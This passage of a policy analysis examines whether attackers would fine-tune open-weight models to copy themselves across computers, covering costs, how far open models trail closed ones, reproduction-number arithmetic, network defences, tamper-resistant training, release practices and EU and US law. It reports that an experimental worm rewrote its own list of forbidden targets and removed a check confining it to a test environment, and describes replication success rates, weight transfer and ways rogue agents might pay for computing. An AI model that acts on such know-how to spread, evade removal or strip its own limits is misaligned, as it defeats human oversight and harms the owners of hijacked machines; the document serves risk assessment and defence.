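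Most of the difficulty is in making the checks good enough. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a check needs many rounds of revision before a model can no longer cheat it. They found experts fairly easy to hire but hard to supervise, partly because contractors may pass the work to a language model. One researcher complained that people use AI to produce buggy copies of websites that are useless for training. Better coding agents will probably make good environments cheaper too, but someone will still need to be able to tell which environments are good.

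A bad environment also wastes the computing power that the actor uses to train on it. If Mechanize's estimate is right, a faulty task that cost $200 could waste $2,400 of training.

### Why a cheap run does not make a cheap project

Suppose an actor hires an engineer for three months at $150,000 a year and trains 11 versions of a small model at $121 each, of which only the last works. The engineer costs $37,500 and the training about $1,300. The figure most likely to appear in a headline is the $121 for the successful run, which is about 0.3% of the total.

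Published studies can also understate the labour involved. The paper by Wallace and colleagues has five authors, but they thank at least six other people for help with training or evaluations, and they used training software that OpenAI had already developed. An outsider would have to assemble a similar team and system, although Xiaomi's release of its training software now saves some of that work.

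A founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies trailing the leaders tend to prefer imitation to reinforcement learning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up. Many criminal groups would presumably make the same choice, and the quality of the examples they could get would then limit them.

Published results don't reliably show how many attempts failed. An outside actor would have had to pay to try every method that added little to gpt-oss, and for the trial versions that the Vienna team's $121 leaves out. The table uses guesses for the total cost of failed runs: 5–10 times the cost of the successful run for an individual, 3–5 times for a criminal group, and 2–3 times for a state-backed team, which should be better at working out what went wrong.

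The project could also fail, as OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at cybersecurity largely did. An individual might spend a year of evenings fine-tuning a model and end up with one no better than the one they downloaded.

### What an actor gets by waiting

In the Palisade tests by Air and colleagues, an older Qwen model produced no working copies in 25 runs, while a newer one of the same size produced 4 in 31, with no training for replication. Epoch AI dates the older model's release to 25 February 2026, and the paper came out on 7 May, so the improvement took about ten weeks at most.

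The difference in working copies could be luck. If the two models were equally good, all four successes would come from the newer one about 9% of the time. But the newer model also gained full control of the target in 25 of 31 runs, compared with 9 of 25 for the older one, which is much harder to explain by chance.

OpenAI's closed models improved more clearly on the same task. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, produced no working copies in the 85 runs in which it did not refuse, while GPT-5.4, released the following March, produced 12 in 36. By early May, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B had matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33%, though it used a different harness.

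Instead of training a model, an actor can also spend the money on running one for longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per exploit. The actor could also build a better harness. Air and colleagues cite a finding by the security company AISLE that small open-weight models with well-designed harnesses can match the best models on some offensive tasks.

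### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar ability is a rough estimate of how long an actor would have to wait.

| Estimate | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cybersecurity, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
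| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. To calculate the delay for each day, it finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open one. This test is lenient because an open model can count as having caught up with a somewhat lower score. Requiring a higher score would lengthen the delay from four months to six.

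The true delay may be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus on improving public scores. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best models, so the comparison can miss them.

In cybersecurity, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short exercises. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The result on long attacks is more relevant to replication, which also requires many steps, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

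Open models may take longer to catch up on the hardest tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 when AISI and CAISI later tested it, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match the unusually large improvements in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which it tested in April 2026.

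These delays apply to the best open-weight models, many of which are too large to copy themselves to ordinary machines. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics processor take up to a year to match the best models. An actor who needs a small model may therefore have to wait longer than four to seven months, and could gain more from training one.

### Two readings of the same trend

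Fine-tuning may matter little because general progress overtakes it. A six-month project could finish just as someone releases an equally good model for free. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. An actor who had started fine-tuning GLM-5.2 in June might have had to choose in August between finishing an outdated project and starting again.

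The other reading is that fine-tuning matters because it makes a capability available sooner and in smaller models. GLM-5.3 supports this reading too. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the new version uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stages of training. If this is right, further training can still considerably improve a strong open-weight model. Z.ai has far more expertise than most malicious actors, but a state-backed team might achieve similar gains on a narrower range of tasks.

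The value of training a model early depends on how long the project takes and how long it would be before an equally good model became available for free. A four-month project gives the actor an eight-month lead if the free model is twelve months away, but a six-month project wastes the money if the free model is five months away. A short lead could still be enough for a worm, since WannaCry did its damage within days. The lead would also shorten the time that AISI hopes defenders will use to prepare before open models catch up.

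An actor might be able to renew the lead by training the next open-weight model on the same environments. This requires much less labour than the first project, so it should be faster and cheaper. But environments go out of date as models improve, so the actor would have to keep building harder tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds at it about 70% of the time, because the model has little left to learn from it.

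The first reading is more convincing for large models and for individuals, who work slowly and would probably do better to wait. The second is more plausible for small models, particularly if a well-staffed team trains them on narrow tasks such as installation. Either reading could apply to criminal groups, but many would probably prefer to spend the money on running agents that already work.

### Evidence that would favour one reading

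The most useful evidence would come from fine-tuning one release of a small model for replication and comparing it with the unmodified next release on the same isolated machines. If the newer model did at least as well, waiting for it would be better than fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned model stayed ahead for two or three releases, tests of unmodified models would give defenders too little warning. Evaluators could also repeat the fine-tuning on each new release. If the gain shrank steadily, that would suggest developers' ordinary training is already supplying most of the skill.

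Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on their tests by the end of 2026. If unmodified small models do so by then, an actor has little reason to pay for specialised training, but such training would become more attractive if they fall well behind.

If companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, or published them much later, malicious actors would have to wait longer for better models and would gain more from fine-tuning those already available. The delay for small models is the most important to track, because the best-known estimates mainly describe models too large for most hijacked machines to run.

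Investigators could also learn from real attacks whether attackers find it useful to train models to replicate. If the malicious agents they recover run on unmodified models with elaborate harnesses, attackers have probably found training unnecessary. Modified weights would need closer examination, because many people fine-tune models only to stop them from refusing. If the weights performed much better at replication than a version of the same model trained only to comply, that would be strong evidence that someone had found replication training worthwhile.

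## What limits a replicating agent once it is running

Whether the number of copies of an agent grows after release depends partly on the agent's skill, which training can improve. It also depends on how many suitable machines the agent can reach and how soon people remove it, which training affects much less.

### How many attempts a copy needs

A population of agents grows only if its reproduction number, R, is above 1. In the simplest case, R is the number of attempts a copy makes before it disappears, multiplied by the share of those attempts that produce a working copy.

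At the third hop of Palisade's chain, 6% of the attempts in which the model did not refuse produced a working copy. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on equally weak targets, on average, to produce one new copy. It would need about 70 if refusals count as failures, so an actor who removed the refusals would make growth much easier. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts at the first hop, and at that rate it would need three.

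Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts in a row would take roughly 8 to 17 hours. They also cite the security company Mandiant, which found that the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted 10 days and never ran out of weak targets could make at least 240 attempts, which would put R at about 14. On a poorly monitored network, the agent is therefore more likely to be limited by the number of weak targets than by time.

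If every attempt carries the same chance of getting the attacking copy removed, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, equals the chance of success divided by the chance of removal. To keep R below 1 at a 6% success rate, defenders need to remove the attacking copy after more than one attempt in 17. At a 33% success rate, the threshold rises to more than one in three. A defender who notices an attempt may be unable to remove the attacking copy, because it may be on another organisation's machine, and that organisation has to act.

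### How defences combine

Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy makes 50 attempts before it is removed, and that every target is as weak as Palisade's targets and can run the model. Each row of the table adds one change to the row before it.

| Situation | Attempts before removal | Attempts on suitable, vulnerable machines | R at a 6% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target is suitable and vulnerable | 50 | 50 | 3.0 |
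| Owners repair half the machines | 50 | 25 | 1.5 |
| Only half of the remaining machines can run the model | 50 | 12.5 | 0.75 |
| Defenders remove copies twice as fast | 25 | 6.25 | 0.38 |

None of the three changes would bring R below 1 alone, but any two would. Several moderate defences can therefore stop an outbreak in combination. The example favours defenders in one respect, because an agent that finds one weakness repaired may look for another.

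The 6% rate is probably too high for real networks, because Palisade's agents did not have to find their targets or get past any defences. Outside the laboratory, many of a copy's attempts would target machines that are well protected or cannot run the model, and some failed attempts would alert defenders. However, an actor who fine-tuned the model or improved the harness might start from a higher rate.

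The Toronto experiment cannot be used to estimate R either. The worm made an average of 20.4 copies, or about 0.95 per agent, counting the original. This average is always below 1 when every agent descends from a single original, however fast the population grows, so it does not show that the population was about to shrink. The network also had only 33 machines, and nobody was removing copies. To estimate R, researchers would need a much larger network with active defenders.

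### Finding machines that can run the model

The main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable servers. Air and colleagues say that servers with large enough GPUs are still a small fraction of those on the internet, but that they are growing in number and capable models are getting smaller. The two smaller Qwen models that replicated in their tests are already of a size that Epoch AI considers feasible to run on a consumer graphics card. Home computers with such cards could therefore host a copy, although many are behind routers that block incoming connections.

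The Toronto worm did not need a GPU for every copy, because copies on machines without one sent their queries to captured machines that had one. As Guan and colleagues point out, the worm had no single point of control that defenders could remove to stop it. But each captured GPU machine supports several other copies, so cleaning it may disable all of them, at least until they find another. Defenders with limited time should probably clean these machines first.

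Fine-tuning could relax this limit by making a smaller model good enough. In the table's example, doubling the share of machines that can run the model would raise R as much as doubling the success rate.

### Moving the weights

The largest Palisade model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes at least 16 minutes at a gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. A conventional worm is usually small enough to transfer almost instantly.

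Defenders can also watch for large transfers, which Air and colleagues list among the signs of a replicating agent, along with unusual GPU use, new model-serving software and network scanning. Alarms for large transfers are most useful on networks where such transfers are rare. Companies that run their own AI models routinely move files this large, so they need a way to recognise their own traffic.

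A new copy can also download its weights from a public repository, as some of Palisade's agents did. The infected machine then doesn't have to send them, but the download is just as large. To use this method, an actor who has fine-tuned the model would have to upload the altered weights somewhere the copies can reach, and the hosting provider could take them down.

### Slow copies on weak devices

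Cheap household devices far outnumber GPU servers but have little memory. The television boxes in Anthropic's experiment had 1–4 gigabytes each, according to Centrum.cz, so the researchers had to divide the model Gemma4-26B-A4B among 15 of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, which is slower than most people type.

Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that an agent working at the boxes' speed would need 71–150 hours to set up the software to run a model on a new device. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B would need 28–51 hours. By comparison, conventional malware can start running within seconds.

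Clean-up rates for the Mirai botnet suggest how much this matters. After 14 days, 74% of infections had gone without notification and 92% had gone with quarantine. If infections disappeared at a steady rate, these figures imply average lives of about 10 days and five and a half days. The table shows how many set-ups an agent could finish in each of those periods, one after another.

| Model | Average infection of about 10 days | Average infection of about 5½ days |
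|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5–9 | 3–5 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 1.7–3.5 | 0.9–1.9 |

These figures are upper limits on R because they leave out failed set-ups and any search for targets. For the larger model, quarantine alone might be almost enough to stop growth. The model also depends on all 15 boxes. At the slower clean-up rate, a group that size would lose a box about every 17 hours, so it would have to replace four to nine boxes during a single set-up. Malware of a different design might last for more or less time than Mirai did, so the calculation gives only a rough estimate of the obstacle's size.

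Even a very large fleet of infected devices would have little computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimated that a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100 processors. Centrum.cz gives 40 as the maximum. These figures are consistent with each copy running on 15 devices and producing 0.39 tokens per second, for a total of about 52,000 tokens per second, or 1,300 per H100.

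At the prices that Air and colleagues quote, renting 40 H100s would cost about $100–160 an hour, so someone who wanted computing power would have little reason to hijack two million devices for it. But hijacked devices can also be used to flood websites with traffic. Criminals did this in 2016 with the Mirai botnet, without running any AI on the devices. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that the attack knocked Amazon, PayPal and Twitter offline for many users.

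A replicating agent's copies would share the work of infecting new devices. Tom's Hardware correctly calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time, even at 28 hours each, but this total makes the threat look more remote than it is. Zhou and Freeman expect the population of copies to double within days. Growing from one copy to 133,000 would take about 17 doublings. That is about seven weeks at three days per doubling, or four months at seven days, if nobody removed any copies and suitable devices never ran out. Defenders would have much longer to respond than they had with WannaCry, provided they noticed early.

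### Paying for computers

An agent that rents computers instead of breaking into them has to pay for them. The smaller Palisade models need hardware that costs $1–2 an hour, which is about $730–1,460 a month for one copy and roughly $73,000–146,000 a month for a hundred. A copy has to cover its own rent before it can pay for another, so R exceeds 1 only if the average copy earns enough over its lifetime to establish more than one successor.

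The person who launches the agent could cover the bills, but the population could then grow only as large as that person can afford. It is harder to judge how large it could grow if the agents had to support themselves. In the essay *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) suggests that freelance work, surveys and rewards for reporting software flaws could bring in more than enough to keep an agent running. A single reward can reach tens of thousands of dollars. Rohlf's suggestion seems optimistic for current models, given that Claude lost money running a small vending business with human help. Many identical copies would also compete for the same work.

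An agent could earn far more from crime than from legal work. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. But crime attracts the police and gives a cloud provider a reason to close the agent's account. Providers' checks on customers may also prevent the agent from opening an account.

### An agent that its maker cannot recall

The Toronto researchers built limits into their worm, including a list of network addresses it was not allowed to attack. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that the worm found the list in its own code and rewrote it without being told to. In another case, copies kept crashing on certain machines because of a faulty check, apparently meant to confirm they were still in the test environment. The parent worm removed the check and tried again.

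Besides these limits, the researchers relied on controlling the network from outside the worm's machines. A malicious actor who releases an agent on the internet would not have that control. If they told the agent to spare hospitals, or computers in their own country, they could not rely on it to obey once the instruction hindered its spread.

This may make fewer people willing to launch such an agent, but it does not lower R. The agent can read about new weaknesses by itself, but a maker who runs no command server cannot send it better weights when defenders learn how to stop it.

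### What the researchers recommend

Guan and colleagues recommend detecting AI-driven worms, repairing weaknesses before an attacker finds them, and restricting what a captured machine can reach. Detection shortens the time a copy runs, repairs make its attacks less likely to succeed, and restrictions leave it fewer targets.

The worm's developers suggest adapting it into a tool that finds and fixes weaknesses on its owner's network. Help Net Security likewise describes using AI to simulate attacks on one's own systems as a priority. The flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had had a patch for months before either worm struck, but many organisations still had not installed it. Speed matters more now because an agent that can use a weakness within days of its publication would leave them much less time. Some weaknesses are faulty settings, which no software update will correct.

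The main way to restrict a captured machine is segmentation, which divides a network into parts with little access to one another. Zero trust goes further by requiring proof of identity for each request, even from inside the network. Both can work against undiscovered weaknesses, because an agent cannot attack a machine it cannot reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that defenders can cancel stolen passwords and isolate infected machines. The Toronto experiment cannot show how much each of these measures would lower R.

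Cybernews reports that Anthropic's researchers advise people to harden their systems so that replicators spread less easily, but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". Preparing for that world matters most for household devices, whose owners rarely have security staff. Centrum.cz reports that the Czech cybersecurity agency advises changing default passwords, installing updates and retiring devices that no longer receive them. The Mirai figures suggest that internet providers can also help considerably by quarantining infected homes.

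### Whether defenders could contain it

Rohlf considers autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, and argues that people who fear it rarely examine the economics or the history of similar software. Early internet worms could reach more than a tenth of all connected machines within hours, but large outbreaks became less common in the 2010s. Rohlf attributes this partly to better detection, faster patching, more varied systems and organised efforts to shut outbreaks down. Attackers also came to gain more from using a valuable software flaw for espionage or crime than from using it in a conspicuous worm that would quickly expose it.

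Parts of this argument are now weaker. Rohlf wrote that no existing model could break into systems well enough, but after the experiments of 2026 that is no longer true, at least for weak targets. Varied systems offer less protection against an agent that can work out a different attack for each machine, and secret flaws matter less to a worm that relies on known ones. Rohlf's points about skilled defenders and organised clean-up still stand, because the replication experiments did not test the agents against either. Many attackers also probably still prefer to avoid attention.

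Reactions to Anthropic's study were similarly divided. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration". A month before the study, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of an AI botnet, critics objected that models were too large to move efficiently and could not get enough computing power to operate independently. The study was an early attempt to explain how an agent might overcome both problems. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but that the break-in Anthropic tested was trivial. He thinks AI will mainly automate work that botnet makers already do, such as adapting malware to each new type of device. That would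 still matter to defenders because it would make botnets cheaper to build.

Some AI safety researchers make a weaker claim than the one Rohlf attacks. They accept that governments and companies could keep rogue agents off most of the world's processors, and that such agents would struggle to compete with a large organisation. But they argue that processors are scattered across many countries, and that if the agents worked in many separate groups, defenders could shut down most of them without eliminating the rest. Others reply that the more agents there are, the easier they are to detect.

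These positions are compatible, because R varies from place to place. It might be 0.5 on well-run company networks and 1.2 among neglected devices. Agents would then keep dying out on the company networks but persist among the neglected devices and occasionally spread back. If growth also drew more attention, the population would tend to settle at a size where R was about 1. With the computing power that Anthropic estimates for two million cheap devices, the population would be closer to a lasting nuisance, like existing botnets, than to a rival for any large AI company. Smaller and more capable models, or access to data-centre GPUs, would make it more dangerous.

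## What developers, compute providers and governments can do

A model's developer can act earlier than network defenders, who deal with a replicating agent after someone has launched it. The developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, make it harder to retrain, or keep the weights private. Once the weights are public, the developer has little influence, and most of the remaining options belong to companies that rent out computing power and to governments.

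### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing documents about it from the training data. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. By contrast, when Che and colleagues tried to remove knowledge after training, fine-tuning on at most 128 examples restored much of it.

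Casper and colleagues, five of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also removed many harmless documents. They note that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why it worked in one case and not the other. Mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter failed. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science protects a model better than filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity.

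Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing replication. An agent that copies itself has to move large files, install missing software, start a service and check that it works. Many manuals and forum posts explain these tasks, and a model trained without them would be of little use to programmers or system administrators. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are easier to filter because they appear in few documents and hardly any customers need them.

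Knowledge of how to break into computers is rarer, but people who protect computers need much of it too. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive work. They also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. The ability to replicate probably can, since the Fudan models copied themselves without any special training.

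An agent can also look up what its model never learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and the Toronto worm read published security advisories while it ran. Filtering might therefore make an individual's agent slightly worse at breaking into computers, but it would probably not prevent any of the likely actors from building a self-replicating agent.

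### Training that resists tampering

A developer can try to make the finished model hard to retrain instead of removing knowledge from it. Most of these defences target imitation, in which the attacker supplies examples of harmful answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TokenBuncher* that reinforcement learning is the more serious threat. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reduced the models' general ability 25.2% less than imitation did, and the resulting models did 50.1% better on a test of complex harmful tasks.

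Their defence relies on the fact that reinforcement learning needs variety. If all of a model's attempts at a task turn out the same, the training has no better attempt to reinforce. The developer therefore trains the model in advance to give nearly the same safe answer to every harmful request. This lowers the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their variety, before an attacker can exploit it. A further component adds small random disturbances that hardly affect normal use but grow if someone trains the model towards harmful answers, so its ability on harmful tasks collapses.

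Feng and colleagues tested the defence on three models with four reinforcement learning algorithms. It lowered the models' harmfulness scores after an attack by 52.4%, compared with 2.7% and 10.1% for two earlier defences, and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by only 0.3%. They also attacked the defence using different training settings, data and objectives, and report that it remained effective.

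These results are promising against the intended attacker, who wants to unlock a model cheaply and cannot afford extensive further training. That description fits an individual and some criminal groups, but not a state-backed team with millions of dollars. Even against a cheaper attack, the defence must be combined with another one if the attacker starts with imitation. The record of earlier defences is also a reason for caution, because they worked well against imitation but largely failed when attackers switched to reinforcement learning.

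The method is less clearly useful against replication, because it relies on the developer identifying harmful requests, and most steps of replication look like ordinary system administration. A developer who extended the defence to all such work would also stop honest customers from training the model to do it better.

NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompt-based attacks. Tamper resistance can only make removing them harder. Malicious actors can avoid that difficulty by choosing a model without tamper resistance, so this protection would have to be in every capable open-weight model, including those that people have already downloaded.

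### What a test before release should compare

Through worst-case testing, such as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, a developer can learn what others could do with a model if its weights were published. The testing does not make the model safer, and the developer still has to decide how much danger is too much, which depends on what the model is compared with.

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people can already obtain, while absolute risk is the total danger once the model is available. If developers consider only marginal risk, each can reasonably release a model slightly better than its competitors, and these small increases can add up to a large absolute risk.

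In a hypothetical series of releases, each copy makes 12.5 attempts on suitable, vulnerable machines before somebody removes it, as in one row of the earlier example on network defences. R is again the average number of new copies each copy makes. Every developer withholds a model if it would raise the best available success rate by more than three percentage points.

| Open-weight model | Success rate per attempt | Rise over the best available | R |
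|---|---|---|---|
| Already available | 4% | – | 0.5 |
| Release A | 6% | 2 points | 0.75 |
| Release B | 8% | 2 points | 1.0 |
| Release C | 10% | 2 points | 1.25 |
| Release D | 12% | 2 points | 1.5 |

All four releases pass, but together they allow a population of agents that would have died out to grow. No single developer caused this, and each could truthfully say that its model added little.

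An absolute limit of 8% would have stopped release C. But withholding C would achieve nothing if another company ignored the limit and published an equally capable model, which is the best argument for considering marginal risk at all. Developers could avoid most of the problem by also comparing each model with what was available a year earlier. If release C came within a year of the original 4% model, the rise would be six points and C would fail.

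Which models a new model is compared with matters just as much. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports a test in which models tried to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of attempts and Anthropic's closed model Mythos in 6%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. GLM-5.3 was therefore no advance on the best existing model, but it was a large advance on the other models anyone could download. The comparison with open-weight models is the relevant one for replication, because an agent cannot copy the weights of a closed model.

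Testers also have to look at how a model succeeded. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular warned that a test that measures only success could miss this. In a replication test, a model that has memorized a published solution could look more capable than it would be on an unfamiliar machine.

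### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer can release a model in stages, first giving limited access to some users and watching what they do with it before deciding whether to publish it or keep it closed. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the technical safeguards that suit open-weight models, whose publication nobody can reverse.

In the summer of 2026, two Chinese companies also announced models before publishing their weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model by the British and American institutes around that time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that a month later, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened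 its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Z.ai carried out its evaluation with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

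Two weeks is long enough to discover a serious problem and cancel the release, but much too short for most owners to patch their computers. Many had still not installed the patch that would have stopped WannaCry months after the patch came out. A longer restriction can help them more. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Their head start lasted only about five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

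Delaying the release of a model's weights affects every actor equally, and it helps defenders only if they use the time. Withholding the weights permanently would keep that model from individuals and most criminal groups, though a state-backed team might steal them. Everyone else could still use the next open-weight model from a less cautious company, and if recent trends continue, they would not wait long for it.

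Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available, and that open weights keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Much of what is known about replication comes from independent research on open-weight models. The Fudan team could not have tested 32 models with access to their own weights if the developers had kept those weights private, and the Toronto team built their worm on a model that anyone could download.

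Open-weight models also help security staff. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organisation can run such a model on logs and vulnerability reports that it cannot easily send to an outside company. But the organisation then has to manage access, monitoring and testing itself.

### Replication in the developers' own rules

Some developers publish frameworks specifying which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reduced the role of replication in theirs.

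OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI moved autonomous replication to the research categories, which do not delay a release.

In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason to apply its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. In October 2024, the company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for general autonomy. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing, but not automatically to the stricter safeguards.

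There is a reasonable case for these changes, because an agent that spreads by breaking into computers needs skill in cyberattacks. OpenAI continued to track that skill separately, so a specific threshold for replication may add little. The case is weaker for small models, which could become reliable at copying themselves to badly protected machines while remaining far below any threshold for cyberattacks. Tests of break-in skill also don't measure whether an agent can install a copy of itself on a machine it has broken into.

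Frameworks have limited effect on open-weight models because each binds only the company that adopts it. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies. Replication tests by the developers of those models before each release would probably matter more than restoring the old thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic.

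### Checking customers

An actor who has downloaded a model still needs computers to train it on. Cloud companies can verify their customers' identities, a practice that banks call "know your customer", and can investigate suspicious use. How much of a customer's activity they can see depends on the service they sell.

A fine-tuning service runs the training itself, using the customer's data and settings, so it can inspect both and refuse the job. Feng and colleagues mention that OpenAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines offer such services for reinforcement learning. Inspection can fail, and Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have used fine-tuning services to undermine the safeguards of closed models. But the company still has a record of the customer and can close the account.

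A company that rents out bare machines knows how many processors a customer uses and for how long, but it normally does not look at the data or the programs. Training a small model to replicate would look like any of the thousands of small training jobs that students and businesses run. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. This reporting rule would not catch someone who fine-tunes a small model.

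These checks probably work best against criminal groups. By the earlier estimates, such a group would spend $5,000–100,000 on computing for a successful run, enough to make renting attractive and perhaps to draw attention. A well-organised group could still use false identities or rent through a front company, but the checks would make that harder and give investigators payment records if the agent later caused damage.

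Individuals and states can avoid the checks entirely by training on their own hardware, where no cloud company sees the work. The model the Vienna team trained is small enough to run on a gaming computer. Training needs more memory than running, but a determined hobbyist could buy or borrow suitable equipment. A state-backed team can use a government data centre. An actor who controls hijacked machines can also train on those, although scattered household devices would be nearly useless for it.

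Companies that host models can look for dangerous modified versions and remove them, though there are many to check. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable safeguards, and that researchers have found others trained for malicious tasks. Removal makes a model harder to find, which mostly hinders individuals who rely on other people's work, because someone who trains a model privately has no need to publish it.

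### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is unusual in mentioning self-replication directly. Its preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Under the EU AI Act, developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model, whether or not its licence is open, must test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report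 serious incidents.

The rule therefore covers the largest open-weight models but misses most small ones, which are the easiest to copy to ordinary machines. A developer can also comply by assessing and reducing the risk, and the Act sets no limit on how capable of replication a model may be.

Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model just over the threshold for systemic risk, a third would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. On H100 processors that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, this would take about 2.3 million processor-hours and cost roughly $6–9 million at $2.50–4 an hour. Even the state-backed team in the earlier estimate would spend only $0.5–3 million on its successful run.

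Most malicious fine-tuning would thus fall far below the threshold, but someone who intends to release a worm will not file documentation with the Commission anyway. While the Act can influence which models companies publish, ordinary criminal law has to deal with people who misuse those models.

### What American law requires

No US federal statute requires developers to test whether an open-weight model can replicate autonomously before they release it. Tom's Hardware describes President Trump's meetings with leading figures in AI as an effort to have AI companies regulate their own releases.

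California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Large developers of such models must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The law adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning to the original total, so a company that modifies an already enormous model could be covered after using relatively little computing power itself. The law treats open and closed models alike and does not prohibit the release of either. Few open-weight models are likely to have reached 10^26 operations so far.

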